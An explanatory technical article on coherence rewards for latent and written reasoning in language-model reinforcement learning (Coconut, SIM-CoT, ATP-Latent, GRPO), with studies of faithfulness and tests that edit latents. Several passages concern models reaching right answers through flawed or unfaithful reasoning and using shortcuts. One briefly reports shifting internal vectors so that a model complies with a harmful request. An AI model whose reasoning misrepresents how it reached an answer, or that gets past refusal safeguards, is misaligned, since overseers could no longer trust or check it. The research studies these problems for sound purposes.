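# Coherence rewards for latent and written reasoning in reinforcement learning

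## What a coherence reward measures

A coherence reward is a training signal for language models that reason in steps. A program scores how well a model's steps agree with one another and with its answer. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, then uses this score as all or part of the reward. The main appeal is that nobody has to mark each step as right or wrong, because expert marking is slow and costly.

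Researchers have applied coherence rewards both to reasoning written in words and to reasoning that a model carries out in vectors. The leading example for vectors is ATP-Latent, which Zheng and Lee introduced in *Beyond Imitation* (2026).

### Reasoning in words and in vectors

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its chain of thought is the text it produces between the question and the answer, such as intermediate sums, deductions and false starts. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can write down a partial result and build on it later. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that this is how a model gets around the fixed depth of computation in one pass through the network, since a chain of steps can grow with the difficulty of the problem.

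Many of the tokens in written reasoning exist only to make the sentences fluent. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method meant to avoid them. Normally a model computes a vector at its last layer (the hidden state), converts it into a word, and takes that word as its next input. Coconut skips the conversion and feeds the hidden state straight back in. This is called latent reasoning, and each vector that replaces words is called a latent token. The model switches back to words to give its answer.

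Coconut learns this in stages, starting from ordinary written solutions. In stage *k*, latent tokens replace the first *k* written steps, with a fixed number of vectors per step, and the model learns to predict the remaining text. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a GPT-2 model trained this way reached 34.1% accuracy using about 8 tokens per problem. The same model reached 42.9% with written steps, using 25 tokens, and 16.5% with no steps. Without the staged schedule, Coconut reached only 14.4%. GPT-2 was already a small and old model at the time, so the numbers are now of historical interest, but *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (October 2026) still used Coconut as a baseline.

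The drawback of latent reasoning is that nobody can read the steps. The training loss covers only the text after the latent tokens, so no label specifies what a given vector should contain, and Hao and colleagues state that the vectors are not meant to map back to language. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) likewise notes that people can write a reference solution in words, but there is no human-readable "ground truth" for a vector. One can still pass a latent token through the model's output layer to see which words it is closest to. When Hao and colleagues did this on a maths problem, the top words matched intermediate values of the calculation, which hints at what the token contains but does not reveal a full reasoning step.

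A single vector may also hold several candidate steps at once. When Hao and colleagues made Coconut switch to words after one latent token on a logic puzzle, it gave its highest probability, 0.33, to one branch. After two latent tokens, it gave 0.87 to a concept in a different branch. The first vector may therefore not correspond to any single step. But a coherence reward needs steps it can compare, so ATP-Latent trains a separate decoder model to turn latent tokens into text.

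### Rewarding the answer alone

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The best-known case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company DeepSeek trained the model's first version, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself", apart from requiring the reasoning to be between the right tags. Its accuracy on a 2024 competition maths exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

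The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question it runs as follows.

1. The current model produces a group of *G* answers to the same question, each with its own reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
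3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. An update raises the probability of every token in the samples with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

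Here is a problem from Zheng and Lee. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day? The answer is $18. Suppose a model produces these four samples (invented for illustration):

| Steps | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 − 3 = 13; 13 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 | 1 | +1 |
| 16 − 3 = 13; 16 − 4 = 12; 12 × 2 = 24 | 18 | 1 | +1 |
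| 16 − 3 = 13; 13 × 2 = 26 | 26 | 0 | −1 |
| 16 − 3 = 13; 15 − 4 = 11; 11 × 2 = 22 | 22 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are plus and minus one. If only one of the four samples had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the other three would have received −0.58 each. In general, dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

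GRPO needs samples that differ from one another. A model that reasons in words produces them because it draws each word at random from its predicted probabilities. Coconut computes the same vectors every time for the same question, so methods that apply GRPO to latent reasoning either add random noise to the vectors or, like ATP-Latent, have the model predict a mean and a spread for each vector and sample from that distribution.

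### What the outcome reward leaves open

The sample that computes 24 and then answers 18 receives the same advantage as the clean solution, even though its steps contradict its answer. Every token in it becomes more likely, including those in "12 × 2 = 24".

Real models also reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a 2024 benchmark in which the rate of invalid reasoning with a correct answer reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure doesn't indicate current rates. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, initially solved less than 10% of the time. The model never improved on 30.2% of them, although it kept producing correct answers that training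 could reward. Those answers frequently came with incoherent or plainly wrong steps.

It would be too strong to say that an outcome reward exerts no pressure on the steps. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, worked out how much it exerts. Let *p* be the share of samples with correct reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning ends in the right answer, β the same chance for flawed reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantage is

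$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for correct reasoning,} \qquad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for flawed reasoning.}$$

GRPO makes correct reasoning more common on average as long as α, the chance that correct reasoning reaches the right answer, is larger than β, the same chance for flawed reasoning. If half the samples reason correctly (*p* = 0.5), with α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, correct reasoning gets an average advantage of +0.61 and flawed reasoning gets −0.61. But a flawed sample that reaches the right answer still gets +0.82, the same as a sound sample that does. It is also possible that α is not larger than β. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have biases from its earlier training that produce right answers for bad reasons, and GRPO would then strengthen those biases.

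An outcome reward also stops putting pressure on the reasoning once the model reliably answers correctly. Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward and had another model judge the reasoning. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. The advantage formula makes this hard to repair. When every sample in a group is correct, every reward equals the group mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Chen and colleagues' training set-up drops such groups. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) addresses the same concern in theory, that a model can keep earning reward while systematically relying on incorrect steps.

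Reasoning steps can also have no effect on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning off at each token, forced an answer, and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks. The measure fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1 (zero means the reasoning makes no difference to the answer). On tasks where the reasoning ended up uninformative and had little effect on the answer, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Separate evidence suggests that outcome-only training can make written reasoning less consistent.

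### Coherence, correctness and faithfulness

A coherence reward targets only one of these gaps, though it is easy to assume that it closes the others too. Coherence means that the steps agree with one another and with the answer. Correctness, as used here, means that the answer is right. Faithfulness means that the steps produced the answer. The egg samples can show each property on its own, given some assumptions about what happened inside the model.

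The sample that ends in 26 is coherent because each result is used in the next line and the last result is the answer. The answer is wrong because the steps leave out the muffins. Suppose also that the model's answer was fixed at 26 before it produced any steps, so that changing 13 to 9 in the text would not change the answer. The steps would then be coherent without leading to the correct answer or explaining the model's output.

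The sample that computes 24 and answers 18 is correct but not coherent. Its steps contradict its answer and played no part in producing it. Perhaps the model remembered a near-identical problem from its training data.

The sample that ends in 22 can be faithful even though its reasoning is incoherent and its answer is wrong. It finds 13 eggs, then continues from 15, a number that no earlier step produces. But suppose the model relies on its written steps, so that replacing 11 with 9 in the text changes the answer to 18. The sample is then faithful, because the written steps produced the answer.

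Faithfulness is the only one of the three properties that nobody can establish by reading. The clean solution in the table would look the same whether or not the model used it to reach its answer. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing faithfulness by changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the difficulty in terms of sufficiency and necessity. Reasoning can be sufficient, in that the steps as written determine the answer, without being necessary, because the model answers directly from the question. How often this happens seems to depend on the task. The literature reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, and that in other cases a model may keep producing steps long after its answer is fixed.

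Latent reasoning can fail in two ways instead of one. The decoder's text may not match what the vectors contain, or the vectors may not affect the answer. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that on logical reasoning datasets, two leading latent models could almost always give the same answers without any latent tokens.

Coherence is also weaker than validity, which Nwadike and colleagues use to mean that each step is correct in itself as well as consistent with the rest. The solution "16 − 3 = 12; 12 − 4 = 8; 8 × 2 = 16", with the answer 16, passes a check that each result turns up again later, even though 16 − 3 is 13. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Lee and Hockenmaier define coherence more narrowly, as whether earlier steps supply what a later step needs, and note that many papers treat it as part of validity. They also find that "faithfulness" most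 often means logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to what coherence means here. A reward described as measuring faithfulness may therefore measure something quite different from faithfulness in the causal sense.

### Two meanings of "label-free"

Papers often describe coherence rewards as label-free or unsupervised. This can mean that scoring the steps needs no labels, or that the whole training run needs none, which is a much stronger claim.

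Scoring reasoning steps usually requires labels. People mark thousands of steps as right or wrong, and a model learns to predict the marks. A coherence score is instead computed from the text itself. Most methods, though, add this score to an outcome reward, which needs an answer key. Yu and colleagues keep the reward for correctness and add rewards for reasoning that affects the answer and that a second model can follow. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, to stop the model from mixing languages. This reward needs no labels, but DeepSeek combined it with a correctness reward, and it slightly reduced accuracy.

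Label-free training also removes the answer key. For instance, *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trains models on maths problems using only the format and length of their responses.

ATP-Latent has two versions. In the main one, Zheng and Lee give a coherence bonus only when the final answer is correct, so the answers need labels but the steps don't. In the other, they drop correctness and reward coherence plus a correctly formatted answer. Even this version starts from a model and decoder already trained on a large set of written solutions, so "unsupervised" applies only to the reinforcement learning stage. Without the answer key, the reward also cannot distinguish the egg sample that reaches 18 through 13 and 9 from the one that ends in 26, because both are fully coherent and get full reward.

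## Decoding latent steps into text

To score a solution to the egg problem for coherence, a program has to compare equations. It might check that the 13 in "16 − 3 = 13" reappears in a later step. The likely words that the model's output layer gives for a latent token are not enough for this, so a usable decoder has to produce one complete step from each latent token or small group of them. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a decoder in *SIM-CoT* to stop latent reasoning models from breaking down during training. They did not plan to score its output.

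### The collapse behind SIM-CoT

Wei and colleagues trained Coconut on GSM8K-Aug, which uses GPT-4 to expand GSM8K to about 385,000 problems. The solutions consist only of equations such as "12 × 3 = 36". They gradually increased the number of latents, each standing for one written step. Accuracy generally rose from one latent to four. With five, training sometimes collapsed, and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%.

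They then used the output layer to find the eight likeliest words for each latent. In a healthy model these included numbers and operators. In a collapsed model they were nearly all numbers, so the latents had lost track of whether to add or subtract. The latents had also become almost identical to one another:

| Model with five latents | Average distance between latents | Average distance to vocabulary centre |
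|---|---|---|
| Coconut, normal run | 28.34 | 28.34 |
| Coconut, collapsed run | 4.21 | 39.39 |
| With SIM-CoT | 32.81 | 29.80 |

The vocabulary centre is the average of the model's vectors for ordinary words. Latents far from it have drifted from the kind of input the model learned to process in its original training.

Wei and colleagues blame weak supervision, since nothing in Coconut's training tells the model which latent should hold which step. SIM-CoT adds a second language model, the decoder, with the same architecture as the first. For step *k*, the decoder receives the latent $z_k$, without the question or any other latent, and has to produce the *k*-th written step one token at a time. Its loss is

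$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{t} \log p_\phi(y_{k,t} \mid z_k, y_{k,<t}),$$

where $y_{k,t}$ is token *t* of step *k* and φ stands for the decoder's parameters. The loss is high when the decoder gives the written step a low probability. SIM-CoT adds this to the usual loss on the final answer, with a weight on each.

In the egg problem, the decoder would have to produce "16 − 3 = 13" from the first latent, "13 − 4 = 9" from the second and "9 × 2 = 18" from the third. The error signal passes back through the decoder and the latents into the reasoning model, so training changes the latents as well as teaching the decoder to read them. If a latent recorded 13 and 4 but no operator, the decoder would have to guess between 13 − 4 and 13 + 4, and the loss would push the reasoning model to include the operator.

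With GPT-2, this raised Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% that the same model reached with written steps. The model doesn't need the decoder to answer questions, so users can drop it after training or keep it to read the latents. In one example about a watermelon harvest, the decoder produced 0.3 × 120 = 36, then 120 − 36 = 84, then ¾ × 84 = 63, and then 84 − 63 = 21, the right answer. SIM-CoT models keep producing latents after they reach the answer, and these decode to repeats of it. Wei and colleagues left the repeats out of their illustrations, but a program that scores every decoded step has to handle them.

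Wei and colleagues found that a larger decoder did not help CODI, a method that trains a latent model to match the hidden states of a model reasoning in words. A 1-billion-parameter CODI model scored 52.7% on GSM8K without a decoder and 56.1% with a decoder of its own size. With decoders of 3 and 8 billion parameters, it scored 50.4% and 50.0%. One explanation they offer is that two copies of the same model represent information in compatible ways, while a larger decoder needs an extra layer to translate.

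Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, also used GPT-2 and GSM8K-Aug, and separated the decoder's contribution from that of Coconut's staged training. Staged training alone reached 31.2% accuracy. Adding a decoder raised this to 34.9% with one vector per step and 39.1% with two. They also tried a more rigid way to give each vector meaning, pulling it towards the average word vector of its written step, and accuracy fell to 23.2%. When they trained only on the answer, without training the latents to predict later steps, accuracy was 18.2% with the decoder and 18.3% without it. So the decoder seems to help only when the training already teaches the model to reason step by step.

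To measure how much information the latents held, Chen, Leong and colleagues then froze the trained models and trained a shared decoder to recover the written steps from their latents. For every training method, the decoder's errors grew at later steps in the chain. A decoded fifth step is therefore likely to be less reliable than a decoded first step, even though both look equally well formed.

### ATP-Latent's supervised stage

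Zheng and Lee also use a decoder, but they change the latents it reads because a problem often has several correct solutions. For example, one could solve the egg problem with 3 + 4 = 7, then 16 − 7 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18. The training data contains only one solution per problem, and a model that computes a single fixed vector for each step may learn to copy that solution too closely.

ATP-Latent instead predicts a range of vectors for each latent token. A small two-layer network, the latent head, takes the model's hidden state and outputs a mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for every dimension of the vector. The model then draws the latent token at random:

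$$l_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \text{diag}(\sigma_t^2)).$$

This makes the system a form of variational autoencoder (VAE). A standard VAE has an encoder that turns an input into a probability distribution over vectors, and a decoder that rebuilds the input from a vector drawn from that distribution. Here the reasoning model is the encoder and a second language model is the decoder. But the reasoning model receives only the question and the earlier latents, so it has to work out the written step that the decoder rebuilds, such as "13 − 4 = 9", without seeing it.

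ATP-Latent also adds a stop head, another small network, which reads each latent token and gives the probability that the reasoning should end there. In the same experiments, Coconut used six latent tokens for every problem. With a stop head, a one-step problem can take two tokens and a four-step problem eight.

The supervised loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Enc}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{Dec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{Stop}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

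$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Enc}}$ is the loss from Coconut's staged training, computed on the answer and any written steps that latent tokens have not yet replaced. It makes the latents useful for solving the problem.

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dec}}$ trains the decoder to rebuild each replaced step from that step's latents. If there are more latents than solution steps, the decoder must output an empty string for the extra ones. This discourages the repeated answers that SIM-CoT produced.

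$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Stop}}$ trains the stop head to output "continue" until the latents have covered every step of the written solution, and "stop" from then on. Zheng and Lee want each latent token to carry a similar amount of information. With a fixed number of latents, each one would have to carry more for a long solution than for a short one.

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far each predicted distribution is from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A dimension with mean μ and standard deviation σ contributes

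$$\frac{\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1}{2} - \ln \sigma,$$

and the loss adds up these contributions over all dimensions and all latent tokens. It grows when the means move away from 0 and when the standard deviations shrink. The second effect matters more here, because a model whose standard deviations shrink to almost nothing is back to producing fixed vectors.

The weight β is 0.001 divided by *d*, the number of dimensions in a vector. Dividing by *d* turns the sum over dimensions into an average. Zheng and Lee also divide this term by the number of stages, so with two latents per step it comes to 0.002 times the average over all dimensions. If every dimension has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, each contributes about 3.8, and the term adds less than 0.008 to the loss. For comparison, giving one token of the answer a probability of 0.9 instead of 1 adds 0.105.

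Zheng and Lee kept the weight small because they observed that each latent token works only within a narrow range of values, far from a standard normal, and they gave priority to the reasoning. As a result, the KL term does little to keep the ranges wide. In the example above, shrinking every standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 would add only another 0.005 to the loss.

Both models start from LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Each step gets two latent tokens, with a maximum of ten steps. The supervised stage uses 80% of GSM8K-Aug, or about 308,000 problems, and reinforcement learning uses the remaining 20%. This dataset makes scoring much easier because its written solutions are equations, so the decoder learns to output equations, which a simple program can split at the equals sign. But a decoder trained only on equations may produce a well-formed equation from a vector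 that doesn't encode one.

To test the stop head, Zheng and Lee raised the maximum number of steps after training. When the limit rose from the three steps used in training to twenty, Coconut's score on GSM8K fell from 35.6% to 12.7% and SIM-CoT's fell from 35.9% to 15.1%. ATP-Latent, before any reinforcement learning, scored 40.0% with a maximum of ten steps and 40.2% with twenty. But it used an average of 9.5 tokens per problem in both cases, counting the answer. The stop head ended the reasoning before the higher limit mattered, so the test doesn't show whether ATP-Latent could make good use of more latents. The test also differs from the work of Wei and colleagues, who studied a collapse that happened while they were training a model with more latents.

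### Why a smooth latent space matters

In a smooth latent space, a small change to a vector gives another vector that still stands for a sensible step. This matters for the reinforcement learning that follows, because the varied samples that GRPO needs come from randomness in the vectors. When the model draws a vector $l_t$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$, the update for that mean follows the gradient

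$$A \cdot \frac{l_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t^2},$$

where *A* is the sample's advantage. A positive advantage pulls the mean towards the vector that the model drew, and a negative one pushes it away.

Suppose the mean stands for "16 − 3 = 13". If the space is smooth, some nearby vectors might stand for "3 + 4 = 7", which begins a different solution, and the model can learn which solution works better. If the space is not smooth, any noise large enough to change the step also ruins it. Smaller noise gives every sample the same answer and reward, so all the advantages are zero.

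Zheng and Lee base their case for smoothness on an experiment with GRPO. They added random noise of several sizes to the latents of Coconut and SIM-CoT and trained both with an outcome reward. With a suitable amount of noise, Coconut's average score across four maths test sets rose from 41.7% to 45.5%. SIM-CoT showed no stable benefit, although its latents had received more supervision. They also trained a Coconut model and then applied SIM-CoT's training to it. Reinforcement learning improved this version from 46.0% to 47.1%. They attribute these results to SIM-CoT sharpening the latent space, which leaves less room to explore around each latent.

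This is plausible, but the experiment does not measure smoothness directly, and the order of training could matter for other reasons. Zheng and Lee trained their first SIM-CoT model straight from the base language model, and they acknowledge that reproducing SIM-CoT may require a warm-up stage. That model, which failed to improve, reached 35.9% on GSM8K, compared with 40.0% for the version built on Coconut, so it may have been a poor starting point. The Coconut-based version gained less than plain Coconut (1.1 points against 3.8), which fits the sharpening explanation, but it also started from a higher score.

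The distances in the table above don't settle the question either, because they measure how far apart the latents of one chain are, while exploration depends on what lies immediately around each latent. ATP-Latent's validation loss fell more smoothly than SIM-CoT's during supervised training, but that isn't evidence that its latent space is smooth.

Removing the VAE's predicted standard deviations and KL term lowered ATP-Latent's average accuracy after reinforcement learning by only 0.5 points, and raised accuracy on one of the four test sets. Removing the stop head lowered the average by 0.8 points. The evidence that the VAE itself matters is therefore weak. The broader concern about exploration has more support, since *Latent-GRPO* (2026) also describes serious stability problems when training adds unconstrained noise to latent reasoning.

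### Choices that affect trust in the decoder

A coherence reward treats the decoded steps as a record of what the latents contain. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on what the decoder receives. ATP-Latent's decoder receives only the two latent tokens of one step. If it also received the question, it could solve the egg problem itself and write "13 − 4 = 9" whatever the latents contained. If it received the earlier decoded steps, it could continue from them. In both cases the steps would agree with one another because the decoder is good at arithmetic, so the coherence score would measure the decoder rather than the model that produced the latents.

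*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that language models that describe another model's internal vectors could do well on existing tests using only the input text, without access to the vectors. In a controlled task, their descriptions often reflected their own knowledge instead of the contents of the vectors. The study also found that the vectors held enough information to reconstruct the original prompt. This is a problem for ATP-Latent too. Its decoder never receives the question directly, but the latents may carry much of it, and the decoder is as large as the reasoning model. Restricting the decoder's input makes it harder for the decoder to fill in missing steps, but can't rule this out.

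The restriction could make sound reasoning look incoherent when decoded. If a latent contains something like "subtract four from the previous result", a decoder without the previous result has to guess the number.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, tested how giving the decoder extra input affects accuracy. The decoder in their system, PLaT, normally receives only the current latent. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, PLaT solved 36.2% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt. This rose to 38.5% when the decoder also received the earlier latents, but fell to 31.6% when it received both the earlier latents and the question. When a problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was correct, the normal version scored highest at 80.6%, compared with 78.9% with earlier latents and 80.3% with both. Accuracy therefore gives no clear reason to prefer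 one design. The results also may not carry over to ATP-Latent, because PLaT's decoder writes the final answer, while ATP-Latent leaves that to the reasoning model.

The amount of text that each latent covers also matters. PLaT's main version assigns one latent to every eight tokens of the written solution, which can split an equation between latents. That suits long solutions with no clear steps, but a program that compares equations would first have to join the pieces. At the other extreme, the decoder in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) rebuilds the whole chain of thought from all the latents at once. It conditions each written step on the earlier ones, so its text could hide contradictions that exist in the latents. Hiding them does little harm in that study, which uses the decoder to inspect the reasoning and check answers, but it would make a coherence reward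 much less informative.

A model can also decode its latent steps without a separate decoder. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) trains a model whose own output layer decodes the written steps from its latents, and treats a SIM-CoT-style decoder as a variant. When the model uses its own output layer, no second model can add its own knowledge to the decoded text.

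Another choice is whether to keep training the decoder during reinforcement learning. ATP-Latent's reinforcement learning objective updates the reasoning model and the stop head but has no term for the decoder, so the decoder stays frozen after the supervised stage. If the reward also trained the decoder, the decoder could learn to write coherent equations regardless of the latents. Training it on written solutions instead would avoid this, but would require labels for the steps and would penalise correct solutions that differ from the written one. Freezing the decoder avoids these problems, but the reasoning model keeps changing, and its latents may move away from those the decoder learned to decode.

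Even before any such drift, a frozen decoder may get only the outline of the reasoning right. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) uses one to read latents from a model that writes short programs. The decoded text often matched the general approach of the finished program, but the paper does not treat it as a faithful explanation of the model's computation. A coherence reward for maths needs more precision, since one wrongly decoded digit can make a consistent chain look inconsistent. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that fluent decoded text can be wrong or misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

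Finally, the latents can be continuous, as in ATP-Latent, or come from a fixed list. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, so the decoder reads a sequence of discrete codes. Reinforcement learning can produce continuous vectors unlike any in the decoder's training data, but with a codebook only the combinations of codes can be new. However, two vectors with slightly different contents may get the same code, in which case the decoder cannot tell them apart.

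## Checking that the decoded steps affect the answer

A decoder can turn a latent into "13 − 4 = 9" even if the model works out its answer directly from the question. To find out whether the latents affect the answer, researchers change them and see whether the answer changes. It usually stays the same on logic puzzles and questions about images, but it often changes on arithmetic, the kind of task ATP-Latent does. How often it changes on arithmetic depends on the model.

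### Four interventions

**Deletion** skips the latent reasoning or ends it early, so the model has to answer at once. Accuracy falls if the model needs its latents; otherwise, most answers stay the same. In an example from *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, the model has to work out how many litres of water someone fetches in 5 pails in the morning and 6 in the afternoon, if each pail holds 5 litres. It answered 85 with no latents or one, 55 (the right answer) with two, 165 with three, and 55 again with four or more. It needed some of its latents, but the last two made no difference to the answer.

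**Noise** replaces the latents with random numbers. If the model relies on the latents, its accuracy should again fall, but it could also fall because the random numbers are unlike anything in the training data. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) found one large drop among many such tests, and the intervention that caused it was so strong that the model began repeating itself. A milder version replaces each latent with the average latent at that position, which removes only the information specific to the question.

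**Swapping** replaces the model's latents with those from another question. If the model depends on its latents, many answers should change, often to the other question's answer. Evaluations should report the number of changed answers as well as accuracy, because newly right and newly wrong answers can cancel out in the accuracy score.

**Editing** means changing one latent so that it decodes to a different number, then checking whether the answer changes to match. This is the strictest test, because a model could pass the other three even if its latents held only a rough guess at the answer and the decoder made up equations to fit it.

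These tests are worth running both before and after reinforcement learning. If the model fails them before training, a coherence score has little to measure. A model that passes may still fail afterwards, because training can change how much it relies on its latents.

### Turning a 9 into an 8

Suppose a model answers 18 to the egg problem, and its latents decode to "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" and "9 × 2 = 18". One can change the 9 to an 8 by running the model on a version of the problem in which Janet bakes with five eggs, so that the first step decodes to "16 − 3 − 5 = 8". One then copies that step's latents into the original run and recomputes everything after them. With ATP-Latent, one should also switch off the random sampling, because otherwise the answer might change by chance.

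If the answer becomes 16, the model probably took the 8 from the latents and doubled it, as the decoded text suggests. A single case could be luck, so the test needs many questions and a control. One control is to copy in latents from an unrelated problem whose first step also gives 9, which should leave the answer at 18.

If the answer stays at 18, the simplest explanation is that the model got it from the question without using these latents. Decoding the second step again helps narrow this down. If the step now reads "8 × 2 = 16", the edit affected the later latents but not the answer. If the step still reads "9 × 2 = 18", the edit affected neither, perhaps because the model has another copy of the 9 or recomputed it from the question. An unrelated answer such as 31 would suggest that the edit disrupted the model.

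Using latents from a real question is safer than searching for any vector that the decoder turns into an 8. The search might change only features that affect the decoder but not the reasoning model.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, ran a test much like this on a small CODI model. The model had to start with the first number in a list and, for each later number, multiply its current result by that number, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. For the list 4, 6, 3, the intermediate result is 25 and the answer is 26. Liang and Pan inserted internal vectors from the model's run on another list with the same last number but a different intermediate result. The model's answer changed mainly when they did this at the marker that opens the latent reasoning or at the first two latents.

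In a related test, they changed the second number in the list and then restored vectors from the original run. Restoring them at the opening marker recovered the right answer in up to 100% of cases. Restoring them at the first latent recovered it in about 80% of cases, and at the second in about 70%. Restoring them at later latents never recovered it, although the intermediate result was readable at all six latents.

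The later latents could still have been useful. When Liang and Pan stopped the model from attending to any latent or marker as it answered, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Leaving just one of the first four latents visible restored most of the lost accuracy. The model seems to have stored the same result several times, so editing one latent can have no effect even when the latents as a group are essential.

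They also found that with four or more calculations in a row, only the last one or two intermediate results were reliably readable. If the same is true of a model with a trained decoder, the decoder may have to make up the earlier steps.

### Coconut's latents on exam questions

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, report some of the most negative results for latent reasoning in text. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures. They then compared written reasoning with Coconut, using five latents. In one experiment they swapped the reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

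| Model | Written: accuracy before → after | Written: answers changed | Coconut: accuracy before → after | Coconut: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9 → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7 → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3 → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4 → 71.0% | 23.1% |

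Swapping the latents had little effect on accuracy, though it did change some answers.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal vectors. They then shifted the vectors of the reasoning just enough to make the classifier label a harmful request as harmless, and checked whether the model complied. With Llama 3 8B, this worked 50% of the time on written reasoning and 5% of the time on latents. With Llama 2 7B, it worked 58% and 0% of the time. The gap was small for Qwen (11.9% and 9.6%). Falcon resisted even when they shifted every token, so its result is hard to interpret.

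These experiments probably make latent reasoning look worse than it is. The models learned to use latents on logic puzzles, but many exam questions depend on remembered facts, so there was little reason for the latents to contain anything useful. A written chain is also usually much longer than five latents, and it may include an answer that the model can copy after a swap.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for shortcuts, meaning patterns that predict the answer without any reasoning. They trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on exam questions where 75% of the correct answers were option C. On a balanced test, about 70% of this model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% for a model trained on the original questions.

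They then trained models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and added a passage hinting at the right answer. Accuracy was close to 100% when the test passages hinted at the right answer, 13% without hints, and almost zero when they hinted at a wrong one. A model trained without hints stayed slightly above 60% in all three cases.

Errors caused by the hints rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced latents. But the second round also gave the model more practice with the hints, so the rise doesn't show that latent reasoning encourages shortcuts more than written reasoning does. The experiment shows that a model can use latents and still answer from a superficial cue, in which case a coherent decoded chain would be misleading.

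### Latents matter more for arithmetic

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, deleted the latents of GPT-2 models, and *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* replaced them with averages. Both compared GSM8K with ProsQA, a logic puzzle that Hao and colleagues designed to test Coconut. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

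| Task | Model | Latents deleted | Average latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Coconut | −28.0 | −26.0 |
| GSM8K | CODI | −16.2 | −31.5 |
| ProsQA | Coconut | −0.2 | 0.0 |
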